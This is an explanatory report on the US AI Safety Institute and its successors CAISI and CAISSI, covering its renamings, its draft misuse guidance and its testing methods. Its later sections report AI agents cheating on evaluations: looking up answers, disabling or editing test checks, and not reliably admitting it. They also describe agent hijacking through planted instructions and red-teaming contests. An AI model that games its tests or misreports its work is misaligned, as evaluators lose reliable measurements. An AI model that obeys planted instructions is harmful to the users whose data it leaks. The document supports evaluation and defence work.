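# Publications of the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI

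## What is this office, and how has its task changed?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on how to test and secure them. The Department of Commerce set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office still exists but has been renamed twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Since its founding, it has published draft guidelines for developers and testers, reports on particular models (most of them Chinese) and research notes on test methods.

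### An office without regulatory power

NIST is the federal government's measurement agency. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, provides time services and helps industry agree on technical standards. It does not regulate AI. Neither NIST nor the office, which is part of it, can license a model, order a developer to run a test or fine a company for ignoring its advice. Developers may follow the office's guidelines in full, in part or not at all, and the office tests models before release only when their developers agree.

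The office comes closest to having enforcement power in government purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, under which the office supports evaluations of AI that agencies may buy. A vendor could lose a sale because of a poor result, but the result would not keep its model off the market.

### The safety institute and its strategic vision

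President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department many AI tasks. The department created AISI the following month to support that work, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Much of the early effort went into "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable AI models that could also help someone cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks.

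Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision on May 21, 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul. The vision rested on two principles, which NIST gave as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Together they are a reason to put the institute in a measurement agency like NIST. If nobody can yet measure how safe a model is, better measurement has to come before sound rules and before AI's benefits.

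The institute had three goals. The first was to advance the science of AI safety. It planned to test advanced models and systems for new risks, and to conduct and coordinate technical research. The second was to "articulate, demonstrate and disseminate" safety practices by writing guidelines on assessing models and reducing their risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* lists this work alongside the testing and research. The third was to coordinate with others, especially abroad. Raimondo announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes, as the U.S. Department of Commerce reported at the time, and the Commerce and State departments later hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco.

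*Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), from ANSI, which coordinates private standards-setting in the United States, lists risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

On August 29, 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to get access to models for testing. NIST would receive major new models from each company before and after public release. By November the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

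### The renaming of June 2025

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The institute continued to operate but was later renamed. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to keep the word "safety" in the new name, and that an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without that word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

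A slide that NIST (2025) showed its advisory committee a week later confirmed that CAISI would remain within the agency and work with its other AI programs. The office's tasks changed much more between the strategic vision and the mission in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| | Strategic vision, May 2024 | Mission statement, June 2025 |
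|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety on science | Industry gets a primary contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Tests | Tests of advanced models to find and assess new risks | Unclassified evaluations of risky capabilities, with voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
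| Guidance | Guidelines on assessment and risk mitigation | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Capabilities and adoption of foreign systems; backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems |
| Work abroad | A global network of AI safety institutes | Opposition to burdensome foreign regulation of US technology; US dominance of AI standards |

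CAISI kept the testing, guidance and voluntary agreements, but individual rights and public safety are no longer separate concerns. The word "demonstrable" further narrows the range of risks. A tester can measure today whether a model finds software flaws or helps with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Discrimination, or the chance that a later model escapes human control, is harder to demonstrate this way, and Commerce included neither among its examples. Nearly all the additions concern rivals' models: how good they are, who is adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that a particular input can trigger.

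Observers immediately disagreed about how much this mattered. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the core of the job was intact. He welcomed the focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities and asked lawmakers to give the office enough resources and authority for that work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise described an office that would pay more attention to commercial potential while still evaluating safety.

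Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School (2025) argued instead that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language in the announcement somewhat contradictory, because the office would hold AI to national security standards, yet those standards would not limit innovators. CIO Dive quoted Lutnick complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) called the change a pivot toward national security and deregulation. A year later, the Congressional Research Service described a similar shift across federal policy, from AI safety (such as aligning systems with human values) to AI security (such as protecting them from cyberattack).

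The technical work mostly continued. The office kept studying attacks on AI agents, which it had begun under Biden, and in 2026 it was again working with UK AISI, which had by then replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. But the office's task also depends on which risks are chosen for testing, and the critics are right that safety, in the broad sense of 2024, lost its place among them.

### New assignments, 2025–2026

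On July 23, 2025, the White House released America's AI Action Plan, which turned the interest in foreign systems into an instruction. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) said it had a role in more than 25 of the plan's 90-odd recommended actions. The administration wanted research on leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", published evaluations of their censorship and their alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk.

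Several of the Chinese models the office has evaluated are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, so the office doesn't need the developer's permission. For closed American models, it still depends on agreements with the developers, which the March slides describe. Staff get privileged access before and after release, and they share results confidentially with the developer so that it can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid staff to "jailbreak" the model by writing prompts that make it answer requests it would normally refuse.

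On May 5, 2026, the office announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. These agreements partly filled the gap in coverage. But the arrangement is useful to developers partly because results are exchanged privately, so more agreements won't necessarily lead to more published findings about American models.

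Outside evaluators give the office private benchmarks under separate research agreements. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. Scale AI, one of these evaluators, published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave some of the most sensitive testing to other agencies. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. Models above a threshold become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before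 they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars reading these provisions as a licensing requirement.

The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult several parties when designing the process, including Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed text with a May draft in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that Commerce had been added since the draft. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting a list of officials that does not name Commerce.

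This fits awkwardly with the office's own account of itself only two months earlier, when NIST's slides presented CAISI as the "central hub" for model testing across government and the chair of an interagency taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members included the NSA. The two arrangements can coexist, since CAISI's mission covers *unclassified* evaluations. But in cybersecurity, the NSA is now responsible for the test that determines a model's official status.

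In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors and having NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The second proposal would give NIST a specific task instead of a right to be consulted.

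The administration has not always relied on cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. NIST's testing office does not have the power to order such a suspension.

### "Super intelligence" and the name CAISSI

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. SI covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, and the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

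In the office's recent papers, an "SI system" is any AI system, however modest, even though AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Usage is still uneven. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

NIST complied quickly. It had changed its AI topic page by the day after the order, and by late October the office was called CAISSI. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, with the same examples of demonstrable risk, but replaces "AI" with "SI". The wording on standards also differs slightly. In the 2025 statement, as reproduced by SSTI, a group that follows innovation policy, the office was to help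 industry develop standards together with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory "and other NIST organizations". The current page mentions only "NIST staff", which may reflect some internal rearrangement.

The page also doesn't mention Executive Order 14409, and it still refers to the Department of Defense, which the June order calls the Department of War. The page appears to be an old text with some words replaced. The substantive change came in June 2025, and the 2026 renaming left it in place.

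### What the office publishes, and what each kind of document is worth

The office's numbered documents are its most formal publications. NIST usually releases a guideline as a public draft and invites comments before finalizing it. In file names, "ipd" marks the initial public draft and "2pd" the second. NIST AI 800-1, on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, reached its second draft in January 2025. A draft of NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark tests, followed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices in that draft as preliminary and voluntary. A draft is good evidence of what the office currently recommends, but its wording can change, and even the final version would not be binding.

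Not every numbered publication is a set of recommendations. NIST AI 800-3 is an argument about statistical methods, and NIST AI 800-4 gathers findings on how organizations monitor AI after release. The numbering changed in autumn 2026. The office announced its newest draft, NIST SP 2400-801, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. ("Uplift" is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it.) NIST's cybersecurity program has also put a draft on attacks against AI in the SP 2400 series, so the label no longer identifies this office's work.

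Evaluation reports, such as those on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, record how particular models performed at a particular time. They have no direct legal effect, and their value depends on the quality of the tests. They also become outdated quickly, because a developer can replace a model within months. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and its successor in August.

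Research blog posts are less formal still. The office uses them to report experiments and share methods, often involving agents, which are models that use tools such as email, a browser or a command line to carry out tasks in steps. One post is about agents that cheat on their evaluations. These posts are not agency guidance, but they can influence other testers well before any guideline exists.

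Requests for comment or information carry the least authority, because the office issues them before it has recommended anything. One on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions. The questions indicate which problems the staff consider unresolved, and the replies are the views of the companies, researchers and others who sent them.

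## What does the draft guidance on misuse ask developers to do?

In NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) asks developers to identify who might misuse a model before they train it, test how much it would help those people, add safeguards before release, and then monitor and report misuse. AISI released the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on July 26, 2024, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts sent comments. A much longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on January 15, 2025.

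### Which models and which harms

Both drafts cover deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. AISI's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Accidents, bias and discrimination are outside the scope.

The guidance applies to dual-use foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters. A model meets the definition even if it would need easy changes to perform well at dangerous tasks, or if its developer has added safeguards that block those tasks. The definition includes evading human control among the dangers, but the practices address only misuse by people. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted the need for later guidance on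 accidents and on misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

AISI wrote the draft mainly for a model's initial developer, who knows the design best, can act earliest and decides how others first get access. It sets seven objectives and, for each, suggests practices and the records a developer could keep to show that it followed them. A developer may use a different practice if it explains why that practice works at least as well.

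### Before training: objectives 1 to 3

Objective 1 of the January 2025 draft is to identify potential misuse risk. For example, a developer planning a general-purpose model that might help people carry out cyberattacks would start by forecasting the model's capabilities. It would study "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities, to learn how useful they are for security work, how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards hold up. If the forecast is uncertain and dangerous skills are possible, the developer would plan to test more often during training.

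The developer then writes threat profiles. Each one identifies an actor, the sequence of tasks the actor must complete, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm that would follow. A criminal group seeking ransom and a state agency seeking secrets might use the same model capability differently, so they get separate profiles. In its appendix on cyber risk, AISI says a model could save attackers time (automation), raise their success rate (attainment) or let less skilled people attempt attacks (accessibility).

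Next, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat. AISI wants it to estimate the *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. In the appendix's example, attackers spend 20% of an operation on one task, and the model automates that task completely. Each operation now takes 80% as long, so attackers can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the model adds 25% to the current harm from this kind of attack.

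The harm a new model adds depends on the tools attackers already have. If an existing tool already cuts the original time by 10%, the new model shortens an operation only from 90% to 80% of its original length. The number of attacks then rises by 12.5% (0.9/0.8 = 1.125), half the increase the same model would cause if attackers had no such tool.

AISI warns that real effects won't be this simple, because additional targets may be harder to break into than the ones attackers already choose, and cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the impact by the *increase* in likelihood.

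AISI's baseline includes existing models among the attackers' alternatives, so each release lowers the marginal risk of the next similar model. Several small increases could each look acceptable while the total risk grows. AISI asks developers to update their estimates when the wider situation changes, but not to add up the increases.

For this objective, the draft guidance asks developers to document the proxy models and how they expect their own model to differ, the threat profiles and why they chose them, a plan for updating the profiles, and a risk assessment for each profile.

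Objective 2 is to plan. The developer matches each capability it expects with the safeguards that capability would require. For example, it might decide that training the model to refuse harmful requests is enough for a model that is no better at finding software flaws than those already on the market, but that a clearly better model should go to vetted security teams first. It also sets aside staff and time for this work. It records its criteria, its argument that the safeguards are adequate, and what it will do if tests show that they aren't.

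Objective 3, protecting the model from unauthorized access, applies only "if necessary". It is necessary in this example because vetting users achieves little if someone can steal the model's weights. The developer considers threats from outside attackers and its own staff, and it might require two people to approve any access to the weights. AISI recommends that the developer adjust or halt development if the risk of theft rises, until it can manage that risk. The developer summarizes the evidence about theft and the security measures in place in its documentation.

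### Testing: objective 4

The developer now measures what the model can do and has a red team attack its safeguards. AISI recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to slower, more realistic tests. It should try to get the model's best performance by using good prompts, suitable tools and extra training, because attackers will do the same. It should also keep test material out of the training data.

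Developers can again compare the new model with existing ones. Many cyber benchmarks use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. If the new model does worse on these puzzles than public models, that is some evidence that it won't be much better at finding flaws in real software. A high score is harder to interpret, because the puzzles are smaller and simpler than real systems and are designed to be solvable.

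The red team should have skills, time and access similar to a real attacker's. If the team has less of any of these, the developer can compensate by making the task easier or giving the team more access. AISI also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability for the testers.

For each threat profile, the draft guidance asks developers to record their tests and results, describe their methods in enough detail for someone to repeat them, and analyze how the tests relate to real misuse. For each red-team exercise, it asks them to record the goal, the team's expertise, the time and access the team had, and how far the team got.

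### Release and afterwards: objectives 5 to 7

Under objective 5, the developer puts safeguards in place, assesses the risk that remains and decides how to release the model. Refusals are of limited use in cybersecurity because an attacker and a security researcher may make the same request. The developer could therefore require user accounts and look for suspicious patterns over time. It could also give defenders access first so that they can find and fix flaws. AISI cautions that many organizations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

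If the remaining risk is too high, AISI asks developers to consider changing or delaying the release. It suggests leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after release. It also asks developers to record their safeguards, the evidence that those safeguards work, the access each form of release gives, and why they concluded that the risk is within their own tolerance.

The draft's main weakness is that AISI doesn't say how much risk developers should tolerate. Two developers could follow every practice, get the same test results and still make opposite decisions.

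Objective 6 is to monitor and respond to misuse. In the example, automated systems flag suspicious accounts, staff check them, and an incident team follows a plan it has already rehearsed. The developer also opens reporting channels, promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and pays bounties for reports of flaws. It documents how it monitors use, how it checks that the monitoring works, who handles incidents, its policies on disclosure and researcher protection, and the terms of the bounties. It uses what it learns in the threat profiles for its next model.

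Objective 7 covers disclosure. The developer should publish regular transparency reports on its tests, safeguards, relevant training data and internal decisions, leaving out details that would help attackers. It should share more information with other developers and with companies that build on the model, and report misuse incidents to other developers and to public databases. It should also keep a list of who receives the additional information and a description of how it reports incidents.

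### What changed between the drafts

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes to the draft. In January 2025, AISI made marginal risk much more prominent and included it in the guidance's scope. In the July 2024 draft, AISI had already told developers to compare a model with attackers' other resources, but only in one recommendation about impact and without using the term.

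AISI also added a section on the rest of the supply chain. For example, cloud providers can help protect model weights, and platforms that host models can set terms of service and report misuse. The section also covers companies that adapt models, app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public.

Three new appendices fill more than thirty pages. One surveys ways of measuring misuse risk, which the office later expanded on in its guidance on benchmarks and uplift. The other two apply the objectives to cyber risk and to chemical and biological risk. In the chemical and biological appendix, AISI recommends that developers work with government agencies, which know more about who might attempt an attack. It also sorts capabilities by how much legitimate use they have. Basic identity checks may be enough for help with general scientific knowledge, while capabilities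 useful almost only for harm need tight restrictions and continuous monitoring.

NIST's list leaves out another set of changes. AISI softened several of its strongest recommendations.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities with safeguards, considering the organization's risk tolerance |
| Release | Release only if risk is adequately managed; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If risk cannot be adequately managed, decide whether to modify or delay |
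| Last resort during development | Change the plan or do not develop the model at all | Change the plan, with a delay if necessary |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Choose people able to do the task; independence is one factor |
| Who receives details of risk management | Independent recipients who can make deficiencies public | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |

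AISI still advises developers to keep the same records of why they judged a release safe enough, and to halt development when model theft is too likely. But it no longer mentions canceling a release, and it gives outsiders a smaller role in checking the developer's judgment.

### Which objections AISI met

Open-weight models were a major subject of the comments. Under the July 2024 draft, a developer would publish weights only once it had adequately managed the risk of misuse. SIIA, a software industry association, objected in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that this would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one, which has less control over how people use its model. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* described the draft as focused on closed models from big technology companies. The AI Alliance, a group of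 companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, began its comment by welcoming a Federal Trade Commission statement on open-weight models.

AISI partly addressed these criticisms. It replaced its general advice about when to publish weights with a suggestion that developers first offer the model through an online service and learn from its use. It also added ways for developers to hear about misuse once the weights are public, such as working with hosting platforms. The AI Alliance later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. AISI acknowledges that a developer can close a user's account but still has few ways to take back weights that people have already downloaded.

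Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, wanted more caution on this point. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they recognized the benefits of open models but recommended that developers not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. AISI did not adopt that limit.

More broadly, SIIA complained that the practices went beyond what the science of measurement could support. It wanted AISI to supply technical guidance for each practice and to label a practice "aspirational" if none existed. It feared that lawmakers would turn the recommendations into requirements, and pointed out that Colorado had already written NIST guidance into its AI law. AISI partly met this objection by adding the appendices on measurement and a note that current science may not allow developers to achieve every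 objective fully. But it did not label individual practices, so a lawmaker who copied the list would still have no easy way to tell established methods from aspirational ones. SIIA also asked for a marginal risk approach and for guidance to the whole supply chain, and AISI provided both.

In a related argument, Schuett and colleagues said developers should use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* limits what a model can do before the developer must have adequate safeguards. They argued that risk estimates were still too unreliable to base release decisions on, whereas developers could test capabilities more dependably. AISI dropped its instruction to set a risk threshold for each threat and asked developers to match capabilities with safeguards instead. This follows part of the advice,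 but AISI didn't ask developers to commit in advance to capability levels at which they would hold a model back.

AISI adopted less of GovAI's other proposals. The researchers estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models of the relevant size and type, few if any of which posed serious risks. They proposed stricter practices for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and lighter ones for the rest. AISI kept its definition and said only that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. For the most capable models, the researchers recommended a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. AISI did not add this, and it did not adopt their advice on monitoring agents, whose misuse may show up in their effects on their surroundings rather than in their text.

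### Comments on the second draft

The civil liberties group CDT, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, called the new version "a marked improvement" and praised its guidance for the wider supply chain. It mainly asked that developers consult independent experts, including social scientists, when they write threat profiles, design tests and assemble red teams. AISI had recommended something similar for red teams in July 2024 and then weakened it. CDT also asked AISI to explain the purpose of each record, because vague documentation often doesn't help its intended users. AISI mentions users' privacy only briefly when it discusses monitoring, and CDT asked it to recommend methods that show developers only anonymous, aggregate data about what users type.

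The comments on biology came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which welcomed the new appendix. In its comments, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the center asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk. It suggested a study that gives each group of participants a version of the model with a different level of protection, then compares what the groups can do. This would fill a gap, since AISI tells developers to choose safeguards in proportion to risk but says little about how much risk each safeguard removes.

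The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also worried that testing could be dangerous, because developers might feel pressure to confirm in a laboratory that a model's advice works. It wanted AISI to advise plainly against tests that involve making dangerous, transmissible agents. AISI had said only that organizations usually find safer substitutes valuable. The center also asked AISI to give more attention to accidents and to extend the guidance to large models built specifically for biology, which it considered the greatest source of risk from new pathogens.

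### Where the draft stands

Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025. NIST's page announcing the draft, published in January 2025 and updated that February, gives no date for a final version. The latest account of the draft's status is a note added in March 2026 to a trade article, Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. The note describes the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025 and lists the January 2025 draft as its most recent version. This is weak evidence about the guide's status in late 2026, but it suggests that the office had neither finished nor dropped the guide in the months after comments closed.

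AISI cited the National AI Initiative Act, a 2024 presidential memorandum on national security, and Biden's executive order as its authority for the draft. Trump rescinded the order five days after the draft came out, but the act is a statute and did not depend on it. The draft's two appendices on particular risks deal with cyber, biological and chemical threats, which Commerce also named when it gave the office its new mission in June 2025.

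## How does the office say AI systems should be tested?

AISI ran its first published model tests jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. UK AISI lists two from late 2024: one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published on November 19, and one of OpenAI's o1, published on December 18. Both developers gave the institutes access before release. The institutes tested each model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as Claude's safeguards. They called their findings preliminary and did not conclude that either model was safe.

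In summer 2026, the two offices tested only the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts after evaluators gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On a set of 41 tasks, leading US models achieved full exploits in 20, while Kimi K3 achieved none, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test was easier than an attack on a company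 with a security team.

### Does the benchmark measure the right thing?

The missing defenders are an example of a general problem with *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives an example from mathematics. Evaluators measure how often a model answers math problems correctly, then make claims about its "mathematical reasoning". Those claims may be wrong if the model saw similar problems in training, or if small changes to the wording would lower its score.

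Keller and colleagues also ask which kind of performance a test should measure. Someone buying a customer service system needs to know how reliable it is on average. A security team cares more about the best result an attacker could get from a model, so Kimi K3's single success matters more to the team than the nine failures. They add that many evaluations have no human baseline and that some reports omit error bars. They present most of these problems as open questions. There is no simple formula for construct validity, so an evaluator has to explain why success on the test should predict success at the real task.

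### Cheating on tests

An agent can also score well without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two ways this happens. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have been able to look. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring system without solving the problem. Either way, the score no longer measures the skill being tested. This counts as cheating even if the agent breaks no stated rule and doesn't mean to deceive anyone.

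CAISI recounts in *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* that the evaluation company Scale AI had already caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. CAISI then searched its own old test logs and found that models had cheated successfully on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Intended task | How agents cheated | Share of logs (at least) |
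|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles to find a hidden text | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a specified software flaw | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

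The effect on a single model can be larger than these averages. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI detected only one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, passing the tests without a real fix. It did this on five of 498 tasks, or about 1%, which is enough to change the order of two models with close scores. The rate on CVE-Bench is higher partly because of weak tasks. CAISI analyzed only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

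Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the hidden text in a Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't help because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

CAISI had too many logs for staff to read, so it used language models to search them. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three reviewer models received each log, along with a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked every case of successful cheating they reported. This guards against false alarms, but the reviewers could still miss cheating, so the rates are minimums.

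CAISI also changed its tests, as *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes. It decided to run coding tests offline and to limit agents' internet use in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It also rewrote unclear rules, such as CVE-Bench instructions that did not tell agents they had to use the specified flaw. CAISI advises evaluators to enforce their rules by discarding or failing attempts that break them. Otherwise, a model that follows the rules may score lower than one that ignores them.

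Programmers and attackers use the internet, so an offline test may underestimate what a model can do in practice. Scores are also hard to compare when evaluators use different settings. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading logs those evaluators had posted. CAISI wants benchmark developers to state which tools and rules a test should include.

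The rates in the table come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the rates for current models. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that all the models it had tested for cheating, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had attempted it. According to CyberScoop, the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The finding concerns attempts, so it doesn't show how much cheating raised the models' scores.

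### Agent hijacking

A weak security test can make an agent look safer than it is, just as cheating makes a model look more capable. *Agent hijacking* means planting instructions in data that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. A hijacked agent might send the user's private files to a stranger.

Attackers change their methods, so an agent that resists a fixed list of old attacks may still fail against new ones. In a January 2025 blog post, AISI described testing an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplace, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which AISI developed with UK AISI, succeeded 81% of the time. The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts instead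 of one. Trying each attack only once can therefore underestimate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying.

The next step was to let many people invent attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, in scenarios that included coding and operating a computer. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

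CAISI reports that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less likely, so evaluators who reuse attacks should collect them from the models that are hardest to hijack. Some attacks worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. A buyer could use these comparisons to choose a more resistant model, but would still need to limit what the agent can access.

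### Guidance on benchmarks

NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks, draws on the office's testing experience. It is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. The draft divides its testing practices into three steps: define the objective and choose benchmarks, set up and run the tests, then analyze and report the results.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a coding agent can maintain its payroll software. It would first decide what result would justify using the agent, and then look for a benchmark that resembles the work. SWE-bench Verified might be a poor choice because its tasks come from open-source libraries. Next, it would set the agent's tools, internet access, instructions and computing limit. The limit matters because UK AISI has found that raising it can change an agent's measured ability. Finally, the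 agency would report these settings and the uncertainty in the score, and avoid claims about software unlike that in the test.

CAISI acknowledges that benchmarks can't answer every question about an AI system. It recommends benchmarks particularly for evaluators who are short of time, expertise or money, and says it plans guidance on other types of evaluation. It also asked commenters which practices were established and which were still emerging. SIIA had wanted a similar distinction in the misuse guidance. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may have trouble seeing which objections it accepts.

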